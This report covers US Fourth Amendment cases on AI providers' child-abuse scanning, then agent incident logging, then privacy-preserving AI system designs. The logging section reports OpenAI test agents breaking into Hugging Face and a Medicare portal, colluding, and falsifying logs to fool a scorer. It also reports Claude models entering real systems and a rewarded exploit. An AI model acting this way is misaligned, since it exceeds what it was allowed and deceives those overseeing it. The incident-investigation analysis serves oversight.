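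Anthropic sent 15,079 child-abuse reports in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matching against known files produced 12,614 of them. A classifier that looks for new abuse images produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. A year earlier, Anthropic described only hash matching.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports from companies and the public in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some link to generative AI. Amazon submitted more than 1.1 million of those after scanning data it was collecting to train its models, and its reports contained nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim. Excluding Amazon's, more than 182,000 reports involved people who had, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

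More than half of the reports from xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI were of little use to the police because they lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened. NCMEC noted that xAI's reports improved in early 2026.

### The damaged package

*United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) set the rule on what police may do with a private party's discovery. Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found a tube containing bags of white powder, put everything back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent reopened the package without a warrant, tested a trace of the powder and found that it was cocaine.

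The Supreme Court held that reopening the package was not a search, because the employees had already seen inside it and there was "a virtual certainty that nothing else of significance" was there. The chemical test was lawful because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in hiding that.

The police may therefore repeat a private search but not go beyond it. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a package of films reached the wrong recipient, who read the explicit labels and held a film up to the light but could not make out what it showed. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant. Watching them was a search because it revealed what the recipient had only suspected.

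### Files that no employee has opened

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and with an exact method even a small change to the file produces a different one. When a trained reviewer at Google labels an image as abuse material, the company stores its hash. Software then compares the hashes of users' files with the stored ones and often reports a match without anyone opening the user's copy. The detective who opens that copy is the first person to see it, although a reviewer has seen the same image in someone else's account.

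In an early case of this kind, *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an e-mail, and an NCMEC analyst then opened the e-mail and all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, wrote the court's opinion. He held that NCMEC was a government body or at least the government's agent, so the Fourth Amendment applied to its analyst. He also held that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search, because the message and the other three images might have been private and lawful. The court did not have to decide whether the analyst could have opened only the matched image.

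In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's scan had matched four images in Wilson's account that nobody at Google had opened. An investigator then viewed them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that he learned much more than Google could have told him, because the match gave only a general label and he saw exactly what the images showed.

In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed and added that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. Maher could not have objected when a Google reviewer looked at a stranger's copy of the picture, so the government could not rely on that review to defeat his privacy in his own copy. The court thought the match might well have given police probable cause for a warrant, but the police had not asked for one.

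In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google had matched 156 files in one account, and its staff had opened 31 of them. A detective opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant. The Fourth Circuit held that she needed one, because a user keeps his privacy in a file until somebody has looked at it. The court also faulted the government for offering no evidence that Google's matching was reliable, and pointed out that even perfect matching repeats any mistake the original reviewer made in labelling an image.

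Three other appeals courts accept an exact hash match as a private search. The Eleventh Circuit defends this position most fully in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). The court reasoned that software comparing hashes is less likely to confuse two images than a person comparing them by eye. It rejected the comparison with the film labels in *Walter* because software calculates a hash from the image's data, whereas a label is somebody's description. It also held that the scope of a private search depends on which files the company examined, not on how much detail it recorded.

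| Court and case | May police open an exactly matched file without a warrant? | Did the court exclude the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, *Reddick* (2018) | Yes | No |
| Sixth Circuit, *Miller* (2020), unrelated to the bank records case | Yes | No |
| Ninth Circuit, *Wilson* (2021) | No | Yes |
| Second Circuit, *Maher* (2024) | No | No, because police had acted in good faith |
| Fourth Circuit, *Lowers* (2026) | No | No, because the later evidence was too remote from the search |
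| Eleventh Circuit, *Brillhart* (2026) | Yes | No |

For truly identical files, the Eleventh Circuit has the stronger argument about certainty. Maher most wanted to hide that he had the picture, and Google had already reported that to the police. The objection about labelling is harder to answer. If a reviewer wrongly labelled a lawful picture as abuse material, every match would send another innocent person's file to the police.

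The courts also had different evidence. In *Brillhart*, a witness testified that two files with the same hash are the same file. In *Lowers* and *Maher*, Google itself said that its system finds "exact or very similar" images.

The difference mattered in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), where Google's video-matching tool could flag a video if any part of it resembled known material. The court knew of no decision treating an inexact match as a private search and declined to be the first to do so. It still upheld the conviction. After opening a few files, the detective had applied for a warrant on a prosecutor's advice, and a magistrate judge had told him he did not need one.

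Judge Raymond Randolph, concurring, would have ruled that Johnson had no expectation of privacy because Google told users it would look for such material and remove it. The Fourth Circuit had rejected that argument in *Lowers*, for much the same reasons as the courts in *Warshak* and *Maher*. A provider that is candid about its scanning is therefore less likely to weaken its users' constitutional rights in the Fourth Circuit than it would be under Randolph's view.

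State courts are also ruling on such reports. In January 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of a matched Snapchat video even though a state employee was the first person to view it (State Bar of Wisconsin). The defendant, Michael Gasper, asked the US Supreme Court in April to hear his case, and the justices requested a response from the state (US Supreme Court docket, *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026)). Wisconsin replied that the case was a "poor vehicle" for settling the disagreement (Mealey's, *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026)).

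When police need a warrant, they should usually be able to get one. The magistrate judge in *Johnson* found probable cause from Google's reports alone, and in *Lowers* more than seven months passed before the detective looked at the files. Warrants could still require a lot of paperwork, because more than 2 million of the reports NCMEC received in 2025 led to the United States.

### From known images to new conversations

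These cases all concern e-mail, cloud storage or messaging apps, so we can only infer how they apply to AI chats. An AI provider that matches uploads against its own list of known images is in much the same position as Google.

Some providers scan for matches to hashes supplied by NCMEC, which shares more than 12.1 million of them with 78 companies. NCMEC's analysts check each image at least three times before adding it to the list, which makes labelling errors less likely. But perhaps nobody at the provider has ever seen the image. If NCMEC is part of the government, as *Ackerman* held, a defendant could then argue that there was no private viewing for the police to repeat.

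Classifiers raise a larger problem because they judge material that no one has reviewed. Suppose Nora photographs a rash on her baby nephew and asks her provider's chatbot whether he needs a doctor. The picture is new, so it won't match any hash, but a classifier might still flag it as abuse material. If the provider reported it automatically, a police officer would be the first person to review it.

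That report would not give the officer the virtual certainty that *Jacobsen* requires. The classifier has estimated how closely the picture resembles others, which can produce errors that an exact match to a correctly labelled file would not. Even the Eleventh Circuit might require a warrant, because in *Brillhart* it relied on a person's earlier review of the image and left open whether a private search must involve a human.

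Conversations are harder to judge than pictures because an offender, an abuse survivor, a novelist and a frightened parent may use many of the same words, and a language model has to work out from context which of them is writing. The text is also rarely illegal to possess, because federal law defines child pornography as visual material. A chat that reveals an attempt to entice a child is evidence of a crime, but it may also contain the user's health worries or the names of relatives. An officer who opened it would almost certainly learn more than whether the classifier was right.

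Unlike hash matching, a language model can describe what it found. The Second and Fourth Circuits objected that a hash gave police no information about the picture. A provider using a language model could send a summary stating, for example, that an adult had asked for help persuading a 13-year-old to meet in secret. The police would then learn less by opening the chat, but they could not be sure that the summary was accurate. They would best use the summary in a warrant application, where a judge could ask how often the system makes mistakes.

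Judge Randolph compared Google's software to a dog trained to smell drugs. Courts do not treat a sniff of luggage as a search, because it reveals only the presence of contraband. The comparison supports letting the software scan, but it gives much weaker support for letting an officer open the file. As the Fourth Circuit pointed out, police who have good reason to think a closed container holds drugs may seize it, but ordinarily need a warrant to open it.

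### What an employee's review changes

If an employee reviews the flagged material before the provider reports it, the police can usually review it without a warrant, even in circuits where a hash match alone is not enough. In *United States v. Srogi*, the Second Circuit (2024) relied on the private-search rule to let investigators open images that Facebook had reported, although Srogi disputed that the companies reporting him had reviewed the files first.

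The permission covers only what the employee saw. If a reviewer read six messages from a conversation of 200 and the provider sent all 200, the police would need a warrant for the other 194, much as they needed one for the unopened files in *Lowers*. The provider can help by recording which messages its reviewer read. NCMEC's form already includes a question about whether the company viewed the entire contents of a reported file.

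Human review also removes false positives, which can make up most of what a scan flags. Amazon reported 1,098,047 items in its training data as possible abuse material. After people examined them later, Amazon confirmed only 4,376 and found that the other 99.6 per cent were false positives. The items came from public data rather than users' accounts, so this rate does not measure the accuracy of a chatbot provider's classifier.

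A reviewer who saw Nora's question beside the photograph would probably close the case, but a stranger would then have seen the picture. Review would also remove a protection Nora would otherwise have in the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits, where the police need a judge's approval to look at an unreviewed file. If the reviewer wrongly reported her, the police could look at the photograph without that approval.

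The penalties make that mistake more likely. A provider can be fined for failing to report but not, under section 2258A, for reporting a harmless user. The duty to report also covers "apparent" offences, which the Fourth Circuit read to include images that may turn out to be lawful. This reading gives an uncertain reviewer good reason to report. The law firm ZwillGen welcomed it in *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026) because it should help defeat attempts to narrow companies' discretion to report.

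### If a law made scanning compulsory

All of this assumes that the provider scans on its own behalf. The Fourth Amendment also applies to a private party that acts as the government's agent. To decide whether a party did so, many federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had purposes of its own.

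Under this test, voluntary scanning usually counts as a private search because companies have commercial reasons for it. In *Maher*, a Google manager cited the company's "strong business interest" in keeping its services free of illegal content. In February 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held unanimously that Google had not violated a user's rights by flagging four of his files (The Law Reporters' *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2026)). The duty to report does not turn the scanning into a government search, because that duty begins only after the company has found something to report.

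The analysis would be different if the government ordered providers to scan. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed them to test in some other situations. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to both kinds of test. Railways conducted the mandatory tests under compulsion. The other tests were optional, but the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made plain that it wanted them and claimed a right to see the results.

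If Congress ordered AI providers to scan every chat for signs of child abuse and report what they found, each provider would probably be a government agent under *Skinner*, and scanning private chats would be a search. No judge could issue a warrant for it, because there wouldn't be probable cause to search every user. Defendants could then ask courts to exclude the flagged chats and any evidence the police found by following them up. The law could therefore make it harder to convict some of the offenders whom providers already catch.

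One of the government's answers would be that *Skinner* itself upheld the railway tests without warrants because their purpose was safety, not prosecution. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and given the results to the police. A law that sent every flagged chat to the police would look much more like *Ferguson* than a law that only required a chatbot to stop a dangerous conversation and offer help, which would be closer to *Skinner*.

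The government could also argue that a scan that reveals only contraband is not a search, just as the chemical test in *Jacobsen* was not. That argument might justify a law limited to exact matches with known abuse images, but it would not justify one that required classifiers to read conversations, because false alarms would expose lawful, private conversations.

A third answer is that the companies were already scanning before they were ordered to. This would be a stronger answer if courts looked only at motive, but a company ordered to scan can no longer choose to stop. The railways had their own reasons for wanting sober crews, and the Court still treated the compulsory tests as government action.

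Finally, prosecutors could rely on *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), which generally lets them use evidence that officers gathered under a statute before a court struck it down. This would protect many early convictions, but it would help little if officers kept using the scan results after a court had ruled against the law.

Lawmakers could try to avoid the problem by pressuring companies to scan instead of ordering them to, for instance by protecting a company from lawsuits only if it scans. The optional tests in *Skinner* suggest that strong enough encouragement can also make a company the government's agent. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge could raise a similar question if courts held providers liable for dangers they would have found by monitoring. Criminal defendants could then argue that the provider searched their chats because the law left it no real choice, although a court might find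 a general duty of care too remote from any particular search.

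## The Hugging Face break-in: what incident investigators need from agent logs

Child-abuse scanning and reports to the police target dangerous users, but agents can also do harm that no user asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises when several hundred of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was not part of the tasks OpenAI had set. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, so investigators had to work out what happened from the records the agents left.

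OpenAI let three outside researchers examine those records. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they received and what they could learn from it.

### What the investigators received

The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a wider set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its unedited reasoning, and most were extremely long. The researchers also received a copy of an improvised message board that the agents had used to communicate, which held more than 70,000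 messages and files. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, but they could request more data and question OpenAI's staff.

Nobody could read all of this in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and pick out passages for them to check. This used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The model made errors that took the researchers some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It had also powered the other 5 per cent or so of the agents. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one.

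They established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' reasoning also showed their motive, which a list of the files they opened would not have revealed. They mostly wanted to learn how the software scored their exercises so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

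### Missing and false entries

The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the researchers reconstructed the times and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because a reset of its working environment could wipe recent entries. The researchers estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

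Other entries were false. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had made the log show one command while a different one ran. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they could have missed subtler cases. When the agents reasoned about such tampering, they always wrote about fooling the automated scorer, not people, and they seemed uninterested in altering the record of their reasoning.

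Agents had also gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board but could not rule it out. A provider that wants reliable evidence therefore has to write its logs to a system that the agents cannot reach.

### What each record can answer

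An investigator needs several kinds of record, each to answer a different question. The table uses the example of the stranger's e-mail that made Nora's agent forward a sales contract.

| Record | Question it answers | In Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | What did the agent do, and in what order? | It opened the stranger's e-mail and then sent the contract |
| Messages between agents | Did agents act together, and which one started it? | Whether another agent passed the instruction on |
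| Stored reasoning | Why did the agent act? | Whether it mistook the stranger's text for Nora's instruction |
| Identity and time data | Who was in control of the account at that moment? | Whether Nora, her agent or a thief with her password sent the contract |
| Links across accounts | How far did the incident spread? | Which other customers' agents opened the same e-mail |

Stored reasoning was especially important in four incidents at Anthropic, where Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. Without the reasoning, nobody could have distinguished a model that believed it was in a simulation from one that had noticed it wasn't and continued. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted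 evidence that their surroundings were real. Written reasoning can leave out part of what led to an action, so investigators should still check it against the action log.

Finding links across accounts exposes the most about people who had nothing to do with the incident, because it requires a reverse search of customers' mail activity.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 another OpenAI agent got into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent was researching medical spending and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia,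 the agency responsible, on 10 September, and the agency's staff first saw the e-mail the next day. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

The e-mail came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find and record the incident, and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Keeping logs longer would not have shortened the second delay, because OpenAI already had the evidence. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained about the delay in disclosure (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

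Outsiders then disagreed about whether the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived code from the portal sent visitors to a section that needed no login, so the agent might have gone where the site directed it. But OpenAI's e-mail described a vulnerability that let the model make the server carry out instructions, and the agency's security team confirmed that a vulnerability existed. The log could show exactly what the agent sent and how the server responded, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released it when Martin wrote in late September.

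Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of an incident without the provider's help. According to Martin, the nonprofit lab Transluce used another website's public records to trace attacks on several targets in May and June, and linked the attacks to groups of agents previously attributed to OpenAI. Such records show an agent's requests but not its reasoning or instructions.

### Finding an incident in millions of logs

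Even when a provider has kept the evidence, finding it can take months. *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records. On 29 September, the review found another unauthorised visit, made in June, to a New South Wales government website that held non-public data about bushfires.

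Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after the company reviewed transcripts of its security tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's AI agents had searched 141,000 transcripts and initially missed a fourth case. The company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after the first search, it might never have found the fourth case.

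Investigators may also need to examine records from well before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. In one example, an agent exploited a vulnerability to copy the answer to a task and received a reward for completing it. The attack log alone could not have shown where that behaviour came from.

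### Test agents and customers' agents

None of these agents was working for a customer. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published on 28 September, places the Australian incidents in "internal training and evaluation". Logs from such agents hold little user data, so OpenAI could show outsiders 1,300 unredacted transcripts without exposing its customers' chats. When OpenAI later limited what the researchers could publish, they said the reason was intellectual property. These logs may still contain other people's information if the agents copied it from the systems they entered.

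A log from Nora's agent would hold much more personal information, including messages from colleagues and customers who never dealt with her provider. Investigators who had to read 1,300 transcripts from agents like hers might see parts of 1,300 mailboxes.

If the SCA covers the provider, it could also bar the provider from sharing such transcripts with outside investigators, unless the users consented or another exception applied. The Act lets a service authorise access to what it stores, so the provider could hire the investigators as contractors, but they would then be working for the company they were investigating.

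The legal limits on government access also depend on whose logs are sought. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. A subpoena for test agents' transcripts raises few questions about users' privacy, but the government may well need a warrant under the SCA or *Chatrie* to demand the text in customers' logs.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in the company's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, a customer's agent is less likely to cause such damage unnoticed, partly because the provider monitors it more closely.

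### An invented example: 83 days

Suppose Nora's agent forwarded the contract on 10 June 2026, and the same e-mail reached Tom, a buyer at another company, whose employer runs his agent through the provider's API. Tom's agent forwarded a confidential price list, but the provider's safety check did not flag it. On 1 September, his employer discovers that a competitor has the list and asks the provider for the log.

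By then the act is 83 days old. A log with a 30-day retention period would have been deleted on 10 July, 53 days before anyone asked for it. If the employer had zero data retention, the provider might never have stored a log.

Nora's session, which the safety check caught, would still exist if her provider, like Anthropic, kept flagged text for up to two years. Investigators could learn from it how the attack worked, but they could not count the victims from the provider's logs, because those would lack the sessions the check missed. Tom's employer might have exported its own copy of the log, and his e-mail host might still have the message his agent sent, but neither would show how many other companies the attack had reached.

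A 90-day period would have kept Tom's log until 8 September, leaving a week to ask for it. It would have been too short in the New South Wales case, where the access was at least 91 days old when OpenAI found it. But if use stays constant, a provider that keeps logs for 90 days holds three times as much data as one that keeps them for 30, and litigants and governments can demand all of it.

The provider could instead delete the text after 30 days and, for a year, keep a short record of each action that lists the time, the tool and a code for the recipient. On 1 September, the record would still show that Tom's agent had opened a message and then sent one to an outside address, though not what it sent or why. Users would still lose some privacy, because a year of such entries can reveal a lot about someone.

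### What the reporting laws assume about logs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

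As far as is known, none of these laws sets a retention period for agent logs or gives outside investigators a right to read users' content. The closest rule in SB 53 requires a developer that redacts the safety documents it must publish to keep the unredacted information for five years. European Union law, by contrast, requires companies to keep some logs.

The laws still depend on logs. A California report has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and briefly describe what happened, which a developer can hardly do without records. Explaining why an incident qualifies may even require stored reasoning. Most of California's categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. That category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, and the behaviour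 must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false log entries in the Hugging Face case might look like this kind of deception. Wijk and colleagues found, entirely from the agents' reasoning, that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and not people, which would help OpenAI argue that the entries do not fit the category.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't make a developer look for incidents. A company that deletes its logs after a week, or never searches them, will discover fewer incidents and have less to report. The duty to report child-abuse material has the same weakness. Illinois's audits could help if auditors check whether a developer keeps usable logs and searches them. Auditors could test this on internal agents or artificial accounts, without reading customers' messages.

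The Medicare breach caused no known injury and probably would not have qualified for reporting in California. A report there would also have gone to a state office, not to Services Australia. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 15 August to report the breach under a 72-hour rule and until 27 August under a 15-day rule. The 72-hour deadline looks achievable once a company knows about an incident, since, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI informed New South Wales after a 48-hour review.

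### Keeping the evidence without exposing every user

One way to reconcile these aims is preservation on alert, where the provider deletes most logs on schedule but saves the relevant ones when a safety check flags something or a victim complains. The SCA already gives governments a similar power. They can require a covered provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order or other legal process. Incident investigators outside government have no such power. Preservation on alert would have saved Nora's log but not Tom's, because his session raised no alert until it was too late. The provider could reduce that problem by treating Nora's flag as a reason to save any session that involved the same e-mail.

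Sealed logs would cover Tom too. The provider would encrypt every log and open one only under a fixed procedure, such as one that requires two keys held by different people. Storing the logs separately would also protect them from tampering by agents. But Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for incidents that nobody knew about, and staff cannot do that with sealed logs unless software scans each log before it is sealed. And if the provider can open a log for an investigator, a judge can order it to open the log for a litigant.

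Redaction lets more people read a log but can remove evidence. In Nora's case, the outside address that received the contract is personal information and the best clue to the attacker. The provider could replace each name and address with a code that stays the same throughout the logs. Investigators could then see that hundreds of agents had sent files to the same place, and ask for the real address only when they needed it. Other details could still identify Nora, as in the chats OpenAI prepared for The New York Times, so redaction works best when few people see the redacted logs.

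Vetted access limits who can read the logs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers. What those researchers can examine and publish depends on the terms of their access. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to seven questions and could redact any non-public information from the published report. The researchers write that, apart from omissions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their editorial judgments.

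A LessWrong commenter argued against calling *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* independent, because the researchers' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The objection is strongest for the questions that OpenAI excluded, such as whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Anthropic later agreed to give METR wider access for its investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

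Both sets of terms concern test agents. For customers' agents, investigators would also need a legal basis for reading the text, and they would have to keep it confidential and record everything they open. They should work on the provider's premises, as the METR team did, because a litigant could also subpoena any copy they took away. In Nora's case, they would need the log entries from when the stranger's e-mail arrived to when the contract was forwarded, but not the agent's note about her cardiologist.

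## Systems built so that the provider cannot read or keep user data

A court can order a provider to open any log the provider can open, so some companies have changed their systems to hold less data that they can open. Google did this with Location History, the service whose records led the police to Okello Chatrie. It announced the change in December 2023. By July 2025 it had either deleted the data on its servers or moved it to users' phones, so it now has none to produce in response to geofence warrants.

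### What Google's storage change gained and lost

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to figures cited by the U.S. Supreme Court. Some covered many people with no connection to a crime. Google (2026) described one in its *Chatrie* brief that covered more than a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. Google persuaded a court to block that warrant. Now that the data is on users' phones, it no longer has to fight such demands one by one. EFF had asked for such a change for years. Marlow and Granick of the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, called it "a huge win for our right to privacy" and said that all reverse warrants should now be banned.

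The police lost a way to identify unknown suspects. With a warrant, they can still seize a known suspect's phone and read its Timeline, Google's current name for the record. In Midlothian, they did not know the suspect's name, so they had no phone to seize. Witley reported for Bloomberg that police and others expected some cases to take longer or go unsolved.

Nobody knows how many cases that is. The Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work. Google says it has objected to more than 3,000 of them since 2022, and that the police never replied to over 2,500 of those objections. The police may not have needed the data much, or may have lacked the time to write a narrower warrant.

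9to5Google (2024) reported that users would lose the web version of the Timeline, and Google warned on a help page that they could also lose old visits and routes if they missed the deadline for changing their settings. Users can keep an encrypted backup on Google's servers, and Google said in 2023 that it could not read these backups.

Location History was a fairly easy case because a phone can store and display its own movements. But the most capable AI models run on the provider's servers and have to process readable text to answer. AI companies have tried four designs, each protecting the text at a different point.

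### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider's server receives a prompt, checks it with safety classifiers, generates an answer and then discards both texts. The provider's software can read both texts during processing. The design does not prevent the provider from storing them, so the customer relies on its promise to discard them.

The arrangement is available only to some businesses, so Nora could not get it for her personal account. OpenAI has to approve each customer. Anthropic offers it for Claude Code, its programming agent, to qualified business accounts that ask for it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's version does not cover its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans.

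Providers keep some records even for approved customers. OpenAI scans images for child-abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags, so that a person can review and report them. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may also store text to comply with the law or combat misuse.

Zero retention suits agents poorly because many of their features depend on storage. OpenAI's rules for developers exclude its agent, file-storage and saved-conversation interfaces from zero retention. The agent interface keeps its working data until the customer deletes it, and any outside tools the customer connects have their own retention rules. A company could therefore have zero retention for simple questions and answers, but not for an agent that worked for a week, as Nora's did.

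Anthropic restricted the arrangement for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The document justifies the change with the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Software that does not retain requests cannot connect these attempts. Under the policy, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, for instance after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter.

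Since September, Anthropic has let eligible organisations use its Fable models with zero retention again. For the others, the 30-day rule still applies.

OpenAI criticised such requirements in August and kept zero retention for its own strongest models, but it reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers after written notice. It can then keep their text in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it or, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. A customer that depends on zero retention therefore has to consider that it could lose this protection if it comes under suspicion.

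### Memory held on the device

The second design stores the agent's memory on the user's phone or computer. When Nora asks for a flight, an app on her phone picks the relevant notes from its memory and sends them with her request. The provider's model answers, and the app saves anything new on the phone. The provider would briefly see "prefers aisle seats", but it would not need the note about her cardiologist unless an appointment clashed with the flight.

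If a smaller model on the phone can do the whole task, nothing has to leave the device. Apple's AI features handle simple requests on the phone and send harder ones to a server.

Storing the history on a device does not by itself stop the provider from processing it. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT's desktop app stores conversations on the user's computer by default, including any text it has taken from Apple's Messages app. If the user chooses to store a conversation in the cloud, the messages go with it and may feed into ChatGPT's memories, and the people who sent them would have no say. The article describes a warning that this would create a "side door" around the encryption that protects the messages between phones.

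On-device memory also suits some agents better than others. Nora's agent answers e-mail while her phone is off, so it needs its notes on a computer that is always running. Her phone could also be lost or broken, but if she backs up the notes to the provider in readable form, the provider can read them again.

With this design, the police have to seek the notes from Nora rather than the provider. They can search her phone with a warrant, but she will usually know that they have taken it, and she could have deleted the notes first. Incident investigators would need cooperation from her and every other victim.

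### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects the text while a server processes it. The server's chip encrypts its working memory or otherwise isolates it, so that the people who run the machine cannot look inside. The user needs some way to know that the server really works like this and has not been loaded with software that secretly copies everything. The check that provides this is called remote attestation:

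1. When the server starts, its chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. It also signs a public encryption key whose private half never leaves the protected hardware.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the hash with a public list of approved software.
4. If both are in order, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can open it. If not, it sends nothing.
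5. The server decrypts the request inside the protected hardware, sends an encrypted answer and deletes the text.

Apple announced the best-known system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect and records each version in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The servers have no remote login that would let an administrator read requests. An outside company relays the traffic so that Apple does not see the user's IP address.

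Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and recipient can read them, and Meta wanted its AI to summarise unread messages without the company reading them. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which lets phones use its larger Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Both systems roughly follow the steps above.

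Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to read that software to confirm that it deletes the text, and repeat this after every update. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates, incidents and users' appeals among the unsolved problems of these systems. Tetali leads an OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure.

The hardware has weaknesses as well. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. This let them recover the secret keys that Intel machines use for attestation and the keys of software running in AMD's protected hardware. Anyone with an Intel attestation key could make an unprotected computer pass the check in step 3. Earlier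 that autumn, researchers in Belgium and Britain had broken the protection of older memory with a device costing about $50.

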